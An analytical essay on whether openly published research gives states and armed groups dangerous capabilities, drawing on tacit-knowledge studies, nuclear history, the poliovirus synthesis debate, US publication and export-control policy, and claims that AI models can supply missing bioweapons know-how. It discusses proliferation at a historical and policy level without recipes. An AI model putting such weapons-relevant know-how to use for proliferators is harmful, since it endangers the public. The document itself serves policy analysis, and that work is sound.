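# How far open publication of research transfers dangerous capabilities to states and armed groups

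## What it means for a publication to transfer a capability

Open publication means making research available to anyone. It includes papers, conference talks, unclassified reports, data sets, computer code and trained AI models. Most of this material is harmless, but some of it deals with nuclear materials, rocket engines, pathogens or ways of breaking into computers. Officials and scientists have disagreed for decades about how much this research helps proliferators, meaning states or non-state groups that try to acquire weapons or other dangerous technology that others want to keep from them.

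A publication transfers information to everyone who reads it, but a capability is the ability to do the dangerous thing. A person can read an entire surgical textbook and still be unable to remove an appendix. Whether a publication also transfers a capability depends on who reads it and exactly what it contains.

### Who reads, and what there is to read

Readers differ in their absorptive capacity, the usual term for the trained people, equipment, money and organisation that let them turn published knowledge into results. Some are states with their own laboratories, such as the Soviet Union, which American officials worried about in the 1980s, and China, which they mostly worry about now. Such a state has thousands of trained scientists, factories, and an intelligence service that can steal unpublished work, and its researchers are often already working on the same problem. A poorer state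 may have a few good physicists or chemists and a government willing to pay them, but it struggles to buy specialised equipment and has few engineers who have built anything similar. An armed group usually has even less, with little money and few if any members with relevant training, and it also has to hide.

A proliferator's needs also change as its weapons programme matures. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), an opinion piece by a graduate student in international affairs, quotes the analyst Hyuk Kim's observation that states with maturing programmes shift from buying single-use items to acquiring the technology behind them. If Kim is right, written technical material is more useful to a programme that already has workshops than to one still looking for them.

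The things an author can publish differ at least as much. A scientific result gives the reader a fact, for instance that a certain alloy keeps its strength at very high temperatures. A design gives the shape and dimensions of an object that uses the alloy. A recipe gives the steps for making the object, including the order of operations, the temperatures, the purity of the ingredients and the signs that a batch has failed. With code, a computer carries out the steps, so the reader need not understand them. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, so the reader gets a working system that can also answer questions. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor and cut off.

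Publications do not convey everything that people who work together pass on to each other. Montiel separates technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, from technical assistance, such as training, skills and consulting. Authors can publish the data, but much of the assistance consists of tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from each other and do not, or cannot easily, write down.

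A publication that reports only a result can be more dangerous than one that gives a full recipe or a working model. A bare result can be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to start work, whereas a full recipe for something any hardware shop sells gives nobody a new capability.

### Five premises

Officials often state the worry in a single phrase. In the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), for example, the Trump administration writes that some foreign governments exploit open research environments "to circumvent the costs of research". Taken as a claim about dangerous capabilities, this is really five claims, and all of them have to hold:

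1. The publication contains something the proliferator lacks.
2. The proliferator finds it and understands it.
3. The proliferator has the materials, people and money to use it.
4. The proliferator would not soon have had it anyway.
5. Defenders do not gain as much from it.

A paper can alarm a layman yet contain nothing new to a weapons engineer. According to Montiel, the theory of nuclear weapon design is widely published, but states still guard the engineering of reliable long-range missiles. If so, another article on the theory would add little, while a detailed one on missile guidance might add a good deal. Whether a publication transfers a capability depends on what its particular reader lacks now. Whether that reader would have obtained the same knowledge later is a separate question.

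Finding and understanding the relevant papers may be easy for a specialist, but the literature is enormous, and a reader needs training to recognise which papers matter. The knowledge must also reach the people who would use it, which may not happen just because someone in the country has read the paper. The US National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) suggested that what Soviet scientists learned might not flow readily to Soviet weapon designers, because secrecy kept the two groups apart.

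Montiel asks whether his readers could build the LGM-35 Sentinel, an American intercontinental missile, if they had its blueprints. He answers that most could not, because they would still lack the expertise, infrastructure and materials. He believes that AI and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) are closing these gaps, but he does not measure how fast, so that part of his argument is conjecture.

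The premise people most often forget is that the recipient would not soon have had the knowledge anyway. Counterfactual possession means having the knowledge even if the publication had never appeared, through one's own discovery, theft or another source. The 1982 panel judged that a substantial part of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union mattered little, in some cases because the United States had no monopoly on it. The amount of time a publication saves also matters. If a state would have solved a problem by itself in six years and a publication lets it do so in four, the publication saved it two years, which can matter a great deal in an arms race but hardly at all over a generation. Researchers call such a gain uplift, meaning the increase in success or speed that a source of help gives over a stated baseline.

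Publications also inform defenders. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, attackers learn where to strike and the software's owners learn what to repair. The offence-defence balance of knowledge is the question of which side benefits more. If defenders do, a publication can satisfy the other four premises and still leave the world safer.

### Multiplying the premises

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that a paper does contain something a certain government lacks. Suppose the chance is 0.3 that the government would not have had it otherwise, 0.5 that its scientists find and understand it, and 0.2 that it has the rest, meaning the materials, people and money. Then

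0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%.

None of the three steps looks hopeless on its own, but multiplying the three factors gives a small result. Doubling any one factor doubles that result, so a disagreement over whether the government has the equipment matters as much as one over whether its spies would have obtained the knowledge anyway. The benefit to defenders should be weighed against the harm once the harm has been estimated, not included in the product.

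Even if the product is small for each reader, the chance that at least one reader succeeds can be large, because open publication reaches every reader at once. If twenty governments each had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

The larger difficulty is that the factors are not independent. The correct formula is

P(transfer) = P(N) × P(U | N) × P(M | N and U),

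where N stands for "would not have had it otherwise", U for "understands it", M for "has the means", and the vertical bar reads "given that". Each factor has to be the chance among those readers who passed the earlier steps. Somebody who estimates the three chances separately, over all readers, and then multiplies them can go badly wrong in either direction. Take 100 imaginary programmes, of which 30 would not otherwise have had the knowledge, 50 understand it and 20 have the means. If these traits fell at random, about 3 programmes would have all of them. If the 20 with the means all sit among the 70 that would have had the knowledge anyway, the number is zero. If those 20 sit among the 30 that lacked another route, and all of them understand the paper, it is 20. The same three starting figures fit anything from 0% to 20%.

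In practice the traits go together in a fairly predictable way. A country that trains enough engineers to understand a paper tends to have the equipment to use it, and for the same reasons tends to be able to discover the thing itself or to steal it. Here are three imaginary readers, again with invented numbers, each chosen to fit the kind of actor:

| Imaginary reader | Would not have had it otherwise | Understands it | Has the rest | Product |
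|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with laboratories | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.3% |
| Poorer state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.0% |
| Armed group | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The average of the three products is about 3%. An analyst who first averaged each column and then multiplied would get about 9%, three times too high, because the averages combine the armed group's need with the rich state's workshops, and no reader has both. The figures prove nothing about real actors, but they illustrate a pattern in which those who most need a publication are generally the worst placed to use it, and the reader who gains most may be somewhere in the middle.

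Two things can weaken that pattern. A publication may change the other factors, as when a government pays to build a device only after reading that it works. Some publications also supply part of the understanding along with the information. Code does this to some degree and a capable AI model may do it more, which is a large part of why people debate released models separately from papers.

### The rule the United States settled on

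American officials had to choose a policy without knowing any of these numbers. An editorial comment in Physics Today, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, traced the dispute to the 1976 Bucy report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The Reagan administration ended the dispute, at least for a time, with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, describes university and federal laboratory research as a small but significant target of Eastern Bloc intelligence, and cites the 1982 panel's view that open scientific communication had contributed only a little to Soviet gains.

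The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied work in science and engineering that researchers normally publish and share widely with their colleagues. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded work, agencies must use classification. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

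So the line falls roughly between a scientific result and a design or recipe. But it depends on what a field ordinarily publishes, and danger is considered only when an agency decides whether to classify the research. The directive also covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not apply to companies that fund their own work or to other countries.

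Export-control law has a matching exemption. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern technology with both civil and military uses, explaining a controlled technique to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as a "deemed export" and may need a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that technology arising from fundamental research is exempt from these controls when the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Montiel's statement that government-funded programmes need permission before they share technical data with a foreign national omits this wide exemption.

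The directive still stood in 2026. In March, Mayer Brown called it "still-current" but warned universities that they could not assume the status quo would last. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a list kept by the Association of American Universities, shows the pressure on that status quo. Congress has barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. In January 2026 the Pentagon prohibited collaboration with, and equipment from, companies on its list of Chinese military companies. Universities that take money from the National Science Foundation must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House maintained that American research "remains open" and, in the same passage, proposed to prohibit fundamental research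 funding to high-risk entities.

These measures govern who funds research, who takes part in it and what they must disclose, but they do not change the freedom to publish unclassified results. That makes some sense if the greater worry is what people learn by working side by side, though a Chinese laboratory cut off from a joint project can still read the resulting paper.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. The Commerce Department later indicated that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a replacement that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the rule and removed the control on weights, but tightened the controls on advanced chips and on remote access to them.

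## Published descriptions and the know-how they leave out

The American rule protects the publication of scientific results but does not cover design and production. This division makes sense if published results lack something a proliferator needs, which is usually thought to be know-how. The difficulty of acquiring that know-how depends partly on why authors leave it out.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

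*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so others can store, copy and use it without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The paper's example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a list of instructions. Parents teach their children by showing them and letting them practise.

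Tacit knowledge covers two different things. A great deal of know-how has simply not been written down. An author may leave it out to save space or stay ahead of a rival, or because he doesn't know it matters. Other know-how, like balance, can't be learned from a written description, however long. Some of it may not even belong to individuals. Taber, reviewing a 2010 book by the sociologist Harry Collins, explains Collins's view that an important part of tacit knowledge is located in a society, and that each person draws on it by living there.

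A fuller article or a patient adviser on the telephone can supply know-how that could have been written down but wasn't. To learn the rest, a reader needs practice or time with people who already have the skill.

### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence that papers leave out something essential comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), which followed a group of physicists who were all trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The parts cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days.

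In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he interviewed people at each. He later visited the North American laboratories that the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. They were professional physicists, and there was already a considerable literature on the subject.

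The laboratories that succeeded in building the laser had learned from another laboratory with a working one, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins traced twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody had gone to work in another laboratory for a long period. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and both failed. Scientists who visited a working laboratory often had to go back because their first attempt at home did not work.

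Secrecy is part of the explanation. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for someone else to repeat it. Universities that saw each other as competitors let visitors in and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the know-how they needed.

In other cases the experts themselves did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so failed, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

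The banister rail counts against the view that know-how is a permanent barrier, because one sentence saying that a rough shape was good enough would have removed the problem. Nobody had written that sentence because nobody at the source knew it was true. Collins noticed that later articles gave more detail. One included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the figures. When Collins published, he did not yet know how that attempt had ended. In a later study he blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the twenty years it took Western physicists to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make such work easier to reproduce.

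Collins acknowledged the limits of the laser study. He had picked a new field and experimental work, in which tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see, and he did not claim that building from papers was impossible. One of the British laboratories he studied and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version of the laser. His interviews might have missed a group that had quietly built the laser from the literature, so he looked for one with a questionnaire to every British physics department, a check of grant applications and a citation search, and found none. Most of the British scientists did first learn from print, in a short note in *New Scientist*, that such a laser worked.

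### Attempts to copy the bomb

Findings about a bench-top laser are weak evidence about weapons programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same pattern in nuclear weapons, and MacKenzie reprinted their article, with its evidence in full, in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

The physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected the design to be the easy part. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too easy. Less than three years after the first plans, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory had also taken on plutonium purification, but most of the surprises were engineering problems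 that had not been apparent from the physics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, who said that computer models left out important pieces of the physics and that experienced designers had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and given up, explaining, "It's too dynamic." In the late 1980s the United States had perhaps fifty good designers by one estimate and about seventy by another.

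Such people had a motive to stress that they were irreplaceable, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, but report that laboratory members who favoured a ban agreed about the role of judgement, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The strongest evidence that written descriptions leave out necessary know-how comes from attempts to copy bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. The Soviet designers decided that copying it would be safer than using their own design, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Their chief designer surprised officials by asking for as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. Britain was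 better placed, because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. Its attempt at a copy took five years and produced a different design. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan then spent several years mastering part of it.

All these programmes had more information than any journal would print, and none of them could simply follow the instructions. But the time they took is hard to interpret, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that powers a bomb. Nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had already been available, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to give a figure. They also concede that every foreign programme with a known first test seems to have succeeded at the first attempt. This counts against any strong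 version of their thesis, since some of those tests should have failed if the missing knowledge were so hard to recreate.

They argue that if all design and production stopped for about two generations, the people with the skills would die without successors, and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". Anyone who wanted to rebuild them would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest. They qualify this heavily, because everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, the nuclear power industry would go on training people in related skills, and a crude weapon might need less expertise than the ones their interviewees built. Ritchie (2023) takes up the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

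Nobody has tested the prediction, because no nuclear state with an active arsenal has stopped practising for that long. The United States gave up nuclear test explosions, but according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, its laboratories trained a new generation using supercomputers and experiments that stopped short of an explosion. Senior managers at the laboratories still say the stockpile's reliability depends on expert judgement.

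### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the American government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started the "Nth country" exercise to find out how hard it would be for a country with little technical infrastructure to design a nuclear bomb. "Nth country" meant whichever country came next. The laboratory hired physicists who had just received their doctorates and had no experience of weapons, and it allowed them to use only unclassified information. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden replaced Pipkorn when he left.

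By April 1967 the team had spent three person-years and had a design. The laboratory's experts apparently judged it credible and thought the team could have produced a simpler type of weapon sooner. The government released the summary report in 2003 with so many deletions that outsiders cannot fully check the grounds for that judgement.

This seriously weakens the claim that design depends on years of apprenticeship to older designers, because neither Dobson nor Selden had served one. It does less to weaken the claim that written knowledge is not enough to make a bomb, because they did not have to obtain fissile material, manufacture parts or detonate anything. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, gives an incomplete list of what a state needs besides the will: fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants,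 specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and a test site. Of these, the experiment included only the physicists and the computing power.

A design that looks credible on paper may also fail. Livermore had access to all of Los Alamos's written records when it opened in 1952, yet its first two tests, in 1953, were failures. They do not prove that the records were inadequate, since Livermore had deliberately tried a new design, but they do show that confident calculations do not guarantee a working device.

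Livermore also gave the young physicists basic computing and technical support, and they knew from the start that the task was possible. They had doctorates in physics, and a doctoral student learns from a supervisor which approximations are safe and which numbers look wrong. The experiment therefore suggested that a first, basic bomb design still requires tacit knowledge, but only the general sort that good universities teach, and many countries have good universities.

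How much further a small group could get using only public sources is disputed. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people who had obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, which concluded that such a group would need specialists from several fields and that inexperienced people would probably make mistakes even in publicly described steps. No known group has tried it, so the question remains open.

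### Biological weapons and the poliovirus dispute

Whether know-how is a barrier is harder to judge in biology, where the materials are living things and the equipment is often ordinary. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that knowledge about biological weapons does not pass easily from one group to another, contrary to common belief. In past programmes, including the former American and Soviet ones, she found that acquiring the information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Success depended on the programme's management, the organisation of the work and the scientists' social environment. She found the same constraints in the smaller programmes of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

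Even an organisation with good scientists can fail because they do not talk to each other or dare not report bad results. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that secrecy makes this worse, because a covert programme has to limit what its own people can share. The 1982 National Academies panel had suspected that secrecy hampered the Soviet Union in this way. A group that has to hide therefore has trouble building a well-run laboratory, which no publication can supply.

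Her evidence has limits as a guide to the present. Anyone who looks back at a failed programme will find management problems, so it is hard to say how much of the failure they caused. The great state programmes also wanted dependable weapons in quantity, and a group with lower standards needs less skill. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before genetic engineering existed, so its history does not show how much of the skill now comes ready-made.

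In 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that it had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a sample of the virus. The researchers worked from its published genetic sequence and had a company make the DNA. Many people took this as proof that published information and a mail-order supplier were now enough to make the virus.

Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, disagreed with this interpretation. Wimmer's group had worked with poliovirus for many years. One stage of the experiment required a preparation that even experienced people found hard to make reliably, and the published method did not convey the skill needed to make it. In her view, the experiment's success depended on the skill of a particular laboratory, and other readers of the paper would not automatically be able to repeat it.

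The two sides were partly answering different questions. The synthesis showed that a laboratory could make the virus without first obtaining a sample, which removed a real obstacle. It could not show that the published methods were sufficient for outsiders, because the people who followed them already had experience with the virus. A proper test would resemble Collins's. It would give the literature to competent laboratories that have never worked with the virus and see whether any succeeds without contacting Stony Brook. Such a test should not be run as a public competition, because it could spread the ability to make the virus.

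Vogel's reply also leaves open how rare the missing skill is. If any well-trained virologist could learn it in a few months, the need for it would stop an armed group without scientists but barely delay a state with several virology departments.

### Skill sold as a product

One of the British laboratories that Collins knew failed to build a TEA laser and bought one instead. Two Canadian firms had acquired the rights to manufacture it, and the laboratory got a working laser without learning how to make one. Buyers can now avoid learning many other skills in the same way. Molecular biologists use kits for procedures that once required skill, order DNA from companies and pay other laboratories to run experiments, and machines do some of the repetitive work. If someone else has the know-how and sells the result, a reader may need only the published description.

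MacKenzie and Spinardi treated Iraq as a test of this objection. Its nuclear programme had plenty of money, a good collection of the open literature, relevant computer programs, and specialised equipment bought from firms in at least seven countries. By 1991, some fifteen years after it seems to have begun, the programme had not settled on a final practical design, and the two researchers name the lack of skilled staff as its greatest weakness. The test is imperfect because Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 pushed the programme onto a more difficult route to its nuclear material, and customs officers and intelligence services stopped some of the purchases. Specialists still disagree about how close Iraq was to a weapon. Still, the case shows that bought equipment did not quickly make up for the lack of skilled staff, at least with the equipment of the 1980s.

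Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey made a stronger version of the objection in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, which a blogger at the University of Virginia summarises in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They want analysts to drop the presumption that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They argue that tacit knowledge is a loose label for many smaller abilities, that people can put each of these into words, and that an AI model may therefore be able to explain them. They conclude that AI models available in late 2024 could already give meaningful help, and that developers who count on tacit knowledge as a safeguard underestimate the risk.

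Brent and McKelvey have a point about know-how that is merely unwritten. Most of what held up Collins's physicists was of this kind, and a knowledgeable adviser who answered questions at any hour and had no rivalry with them could have saved them months. Brent and McKelvey's claim that know-how consists of nothing more is weaker. Dividing a skill into parts that someone can describe does not show that a reader can then perform them, just as a complete description of balance does not teach someone to ride a bicycle. They rely heavily on one self-taught terrorist, the Norwegian Anders Breivik, who built a bomb with the help of internet sources. His case shows that such a person can exist, but not how many others failed with the same sources. Chemistry also differs from virology, although they consider his work the more complex. The blogger leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes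 the written parts look deceptively easy. Laboratory trials that give beginners AI help are a more direct way to find out.

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects much less from new tools. He divides the spread of a technology into gaining access to it, putting it to use, fitting it into existing systems and dealing with other countries' reactions. Missing know-how causes the most trouble when people try to put the technology to use. His main example is the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who took plans for uranium-enrichment machines from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and the company had already abandoned the design. The plans also didn't explain why the materials and dimensions were chosen, so the recipients could not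 tell which details they could safely change.

Khan's documents may even have slowed Pakistan down. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its machine, while countries that developed a simpler one by themselves took two years on average. A borrowed design can be harder to build than one a country would have developed itself. North Korea, however, picked a better version of the machine and moved quickly to make the parts at home, and Montgomery thinks this helped to enlarge its stockpile.

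He concludes from such cases that 3D printing, AI and satellite imagery will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. His reasoning fits tools that arrive as objects or files, because a recipient can misuse or misread them without being corrected. It fits less well with a tool that can explain why a dimension matters and suggest what to try when a part fails. None of his historical cases involved such a tool.

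## Independent discovery and the ability to use what is read

People with the skill to use a publication could often manage without it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework around this difficulty in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask when publishing research helps people who would misuse it, and weigh that against how much it helps defenders.

### The Goldilocks zone

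Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker might gain the knowledge in a paper even if it were never published: discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or reading it later in someone else's paper. They deliberately exclude the third because researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing, and if every group reasons this way, everyone publishes. In their view, a researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do.

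The other factor on the attacker's side is absorptive capacity, the ability to use what is read. Shevlane and Dafoe include in this the chance to use defensive knowledge for attack, for example by learning from a detector's design how to avoid it.

As attackers become more capable, the benefit they get from a publication first rises and then falls. It is greatest for those who can apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

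Suppose an engineering journal publishes a new way to stop a very fast rotor from shaking itself to pieces. A national laboratory with two hundred engineers is already testing six solutions, including this one, so the article saves it a few months. A ministry in a middle-income country has thirty engineers and a decent machine shop, but its rotors keep breaking and nobody there knows why, so the article may save it years. A militia with a former car mechanic and a rented garage gains nothing because it has no rotor.

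Who gains most from publication depends on the kind of knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. The national laboratory would not have made it independently, so it gains too. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the hackers' insult for amateurs who run other people's programs, using the knowledge takes almost no skill, so even the militia benefits. A single publication can contain both kinds of knowledge. Its central idea may help the strongest readers most, while the accompanying code helps weaker ones, since a strong laboratory could write the code itself after reading the paper.

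Shevlane and Dafoe argue for this pattern from theory, without measuring it. Nuclear history provides a rough test, but nearly all the readers were governments, and it includes very few actors with little capability.

### The fission papers of 1939

In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Laboratories in Europe and America confirmed it within weeks, because many already had the equipment. Other scientists had nearly discovered fission. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it, and at Berkeley a graduate student, Philip Abelson, was studying the same reaction products when the news arrived. If Hahn and Strassmann had not published, somebody else would probably have found fission within months.

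A bomb also needed a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases enough neutrons to split more atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw this at once, and in February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris not to publish any measurement of those neutrons. When he and his colleagues repeated the request that spring, the group replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported similar work. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this excuse. In April the group reported in *Nature* that each fission released between three and four neutrons on average. The true figure is nearer two and a half, which is still enough for a chain reaction.

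Physicists began contacting their governments within days. In Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German military that the new physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any in existence, and physicists in Göttingen separately alerted the education ministry. In London, George Thomson asked the British government for uranium to experiment with. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by Szilard, that cited Joliot's results and those from New York. In 1940 George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, sent a *New York Times* article on uranium to his father, a geochemist in Moscow, who pressed the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission.

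All these countries had excellent physicists who could easily absorb the papers, and most would have had the same results before long. Open publication changed when they got the results and how much attention the results received, which mattered a good deal in the last months before a war, but it did not decide who succeeded. The German project never got beyond laboratory research. The British project became serious only in 1940, after two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. They reported this to the government in secret.

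### What silence gave away and what it kept back

By 1940 American physicists had come to share Szilard's view, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a voluntary arrangement under which journals held back papers on fission. About a hundred papers on the subject had already appeared.

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force technician, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

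Flerov could draw this conclusion only because he knew who ought to have been publishing. His letter also supported intelligence the government already had. Soviet agents in Britain had reported in 1941 that British scientists considered a bomb feasible, and historians usually give those reports more weight than the letter in explaining why the Soviet Union resumed uranium work later in 1942.

The American decision to withhold one measurement may have seriously delayed Germany's reactor project. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found at Columbia University that pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the result. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe found that German graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities, and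 judged it unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that Norwegian commandos and Allied bombers attacked.

The historian Mark Walker doubts that secrecy was decisive, even though one American paper would have exposed Bothe's mistake about graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame and told the army. In Walker's account, army officials knew that sufficiently pure graphite was possible but thought it would cost too much, while Norwegian heavy water seemed cheap and available. Germany also never gave its project the labour and materials that the Americans gave theirs. If Walker is right, publication would have changed little, because German officials already knew the withheld fact and had decided not to act on it. The physicist Hans Bethe continued to regard Bothe's error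 as crucial, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth's account of its atomic bomb project. It described in general terms how to make plutonium and enrich uranium, but left out the details of how the bomb worked.

The officials who cleared the Smyth report in effect asked whether readers could learn each fact without it. Smyth could include a fact if competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from existing knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded. He could also include a fact if about fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rules assumed that a reader had good scientists, and they did not account for the benefit of having everything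 in one volume, sorted and confirmed by people who had made the project work.

The Soviet Union printed some 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in early 1946. Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow far more than the report contained, but the country's leading physicists could use it to check what the spies had supplied. Only a few people were allowed to see the stolen documents. Because the report was public, thousands of engineers and managers could learn from it what kind of plant they were building and be assured that it would work.

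The first printing of the Smyth Report accidentally disclosed that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. A later edition dropped the sentence, and the Soviet translators noticed the omission when they compared the two. It is hard to say how much time any of this saved the Soviet Union, but a saving of many years is implausible, because the country had chosen its route to plutonium before the report came out and started its first reactor in December 1946.

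### A centrifuge design that anyone could read

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and a bomb needs more than 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The Manhattan Project heavily backed centrifuge work at the University of Virginia but dropped it in 1944 because the machines kept breaking down.

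The solution came from the Soviet Union, where Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, both prisoners, changed how the rotor was supported, damped and driven. Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) recounts R. Scott Kemp's finding that all these changes relied on engineering older than the Manhattan Project. In principle, the Americans could have had a reliable centrifuge during the war. They had more money and talent than any other reader on the scale and still missed the solution, which is a reason to doubt that a capable state will always find one by itself.

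Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, paid for him to rebuild the machine in Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The work was unclassified, so anyone could read his progress reports, which contained diagrams and photographs, and his 1960 final report.

Some AEC officials were alarmed before he had finished. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012) reproduces their correspondence. In December 1959 the AEC's director of classification warned that the technology could reach an "unfriendly nation" such as China. Two months later a colleague told the State Department that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the machine, and that American secrecy would achieve nothing if the Germans and the Dutch continued to publish.

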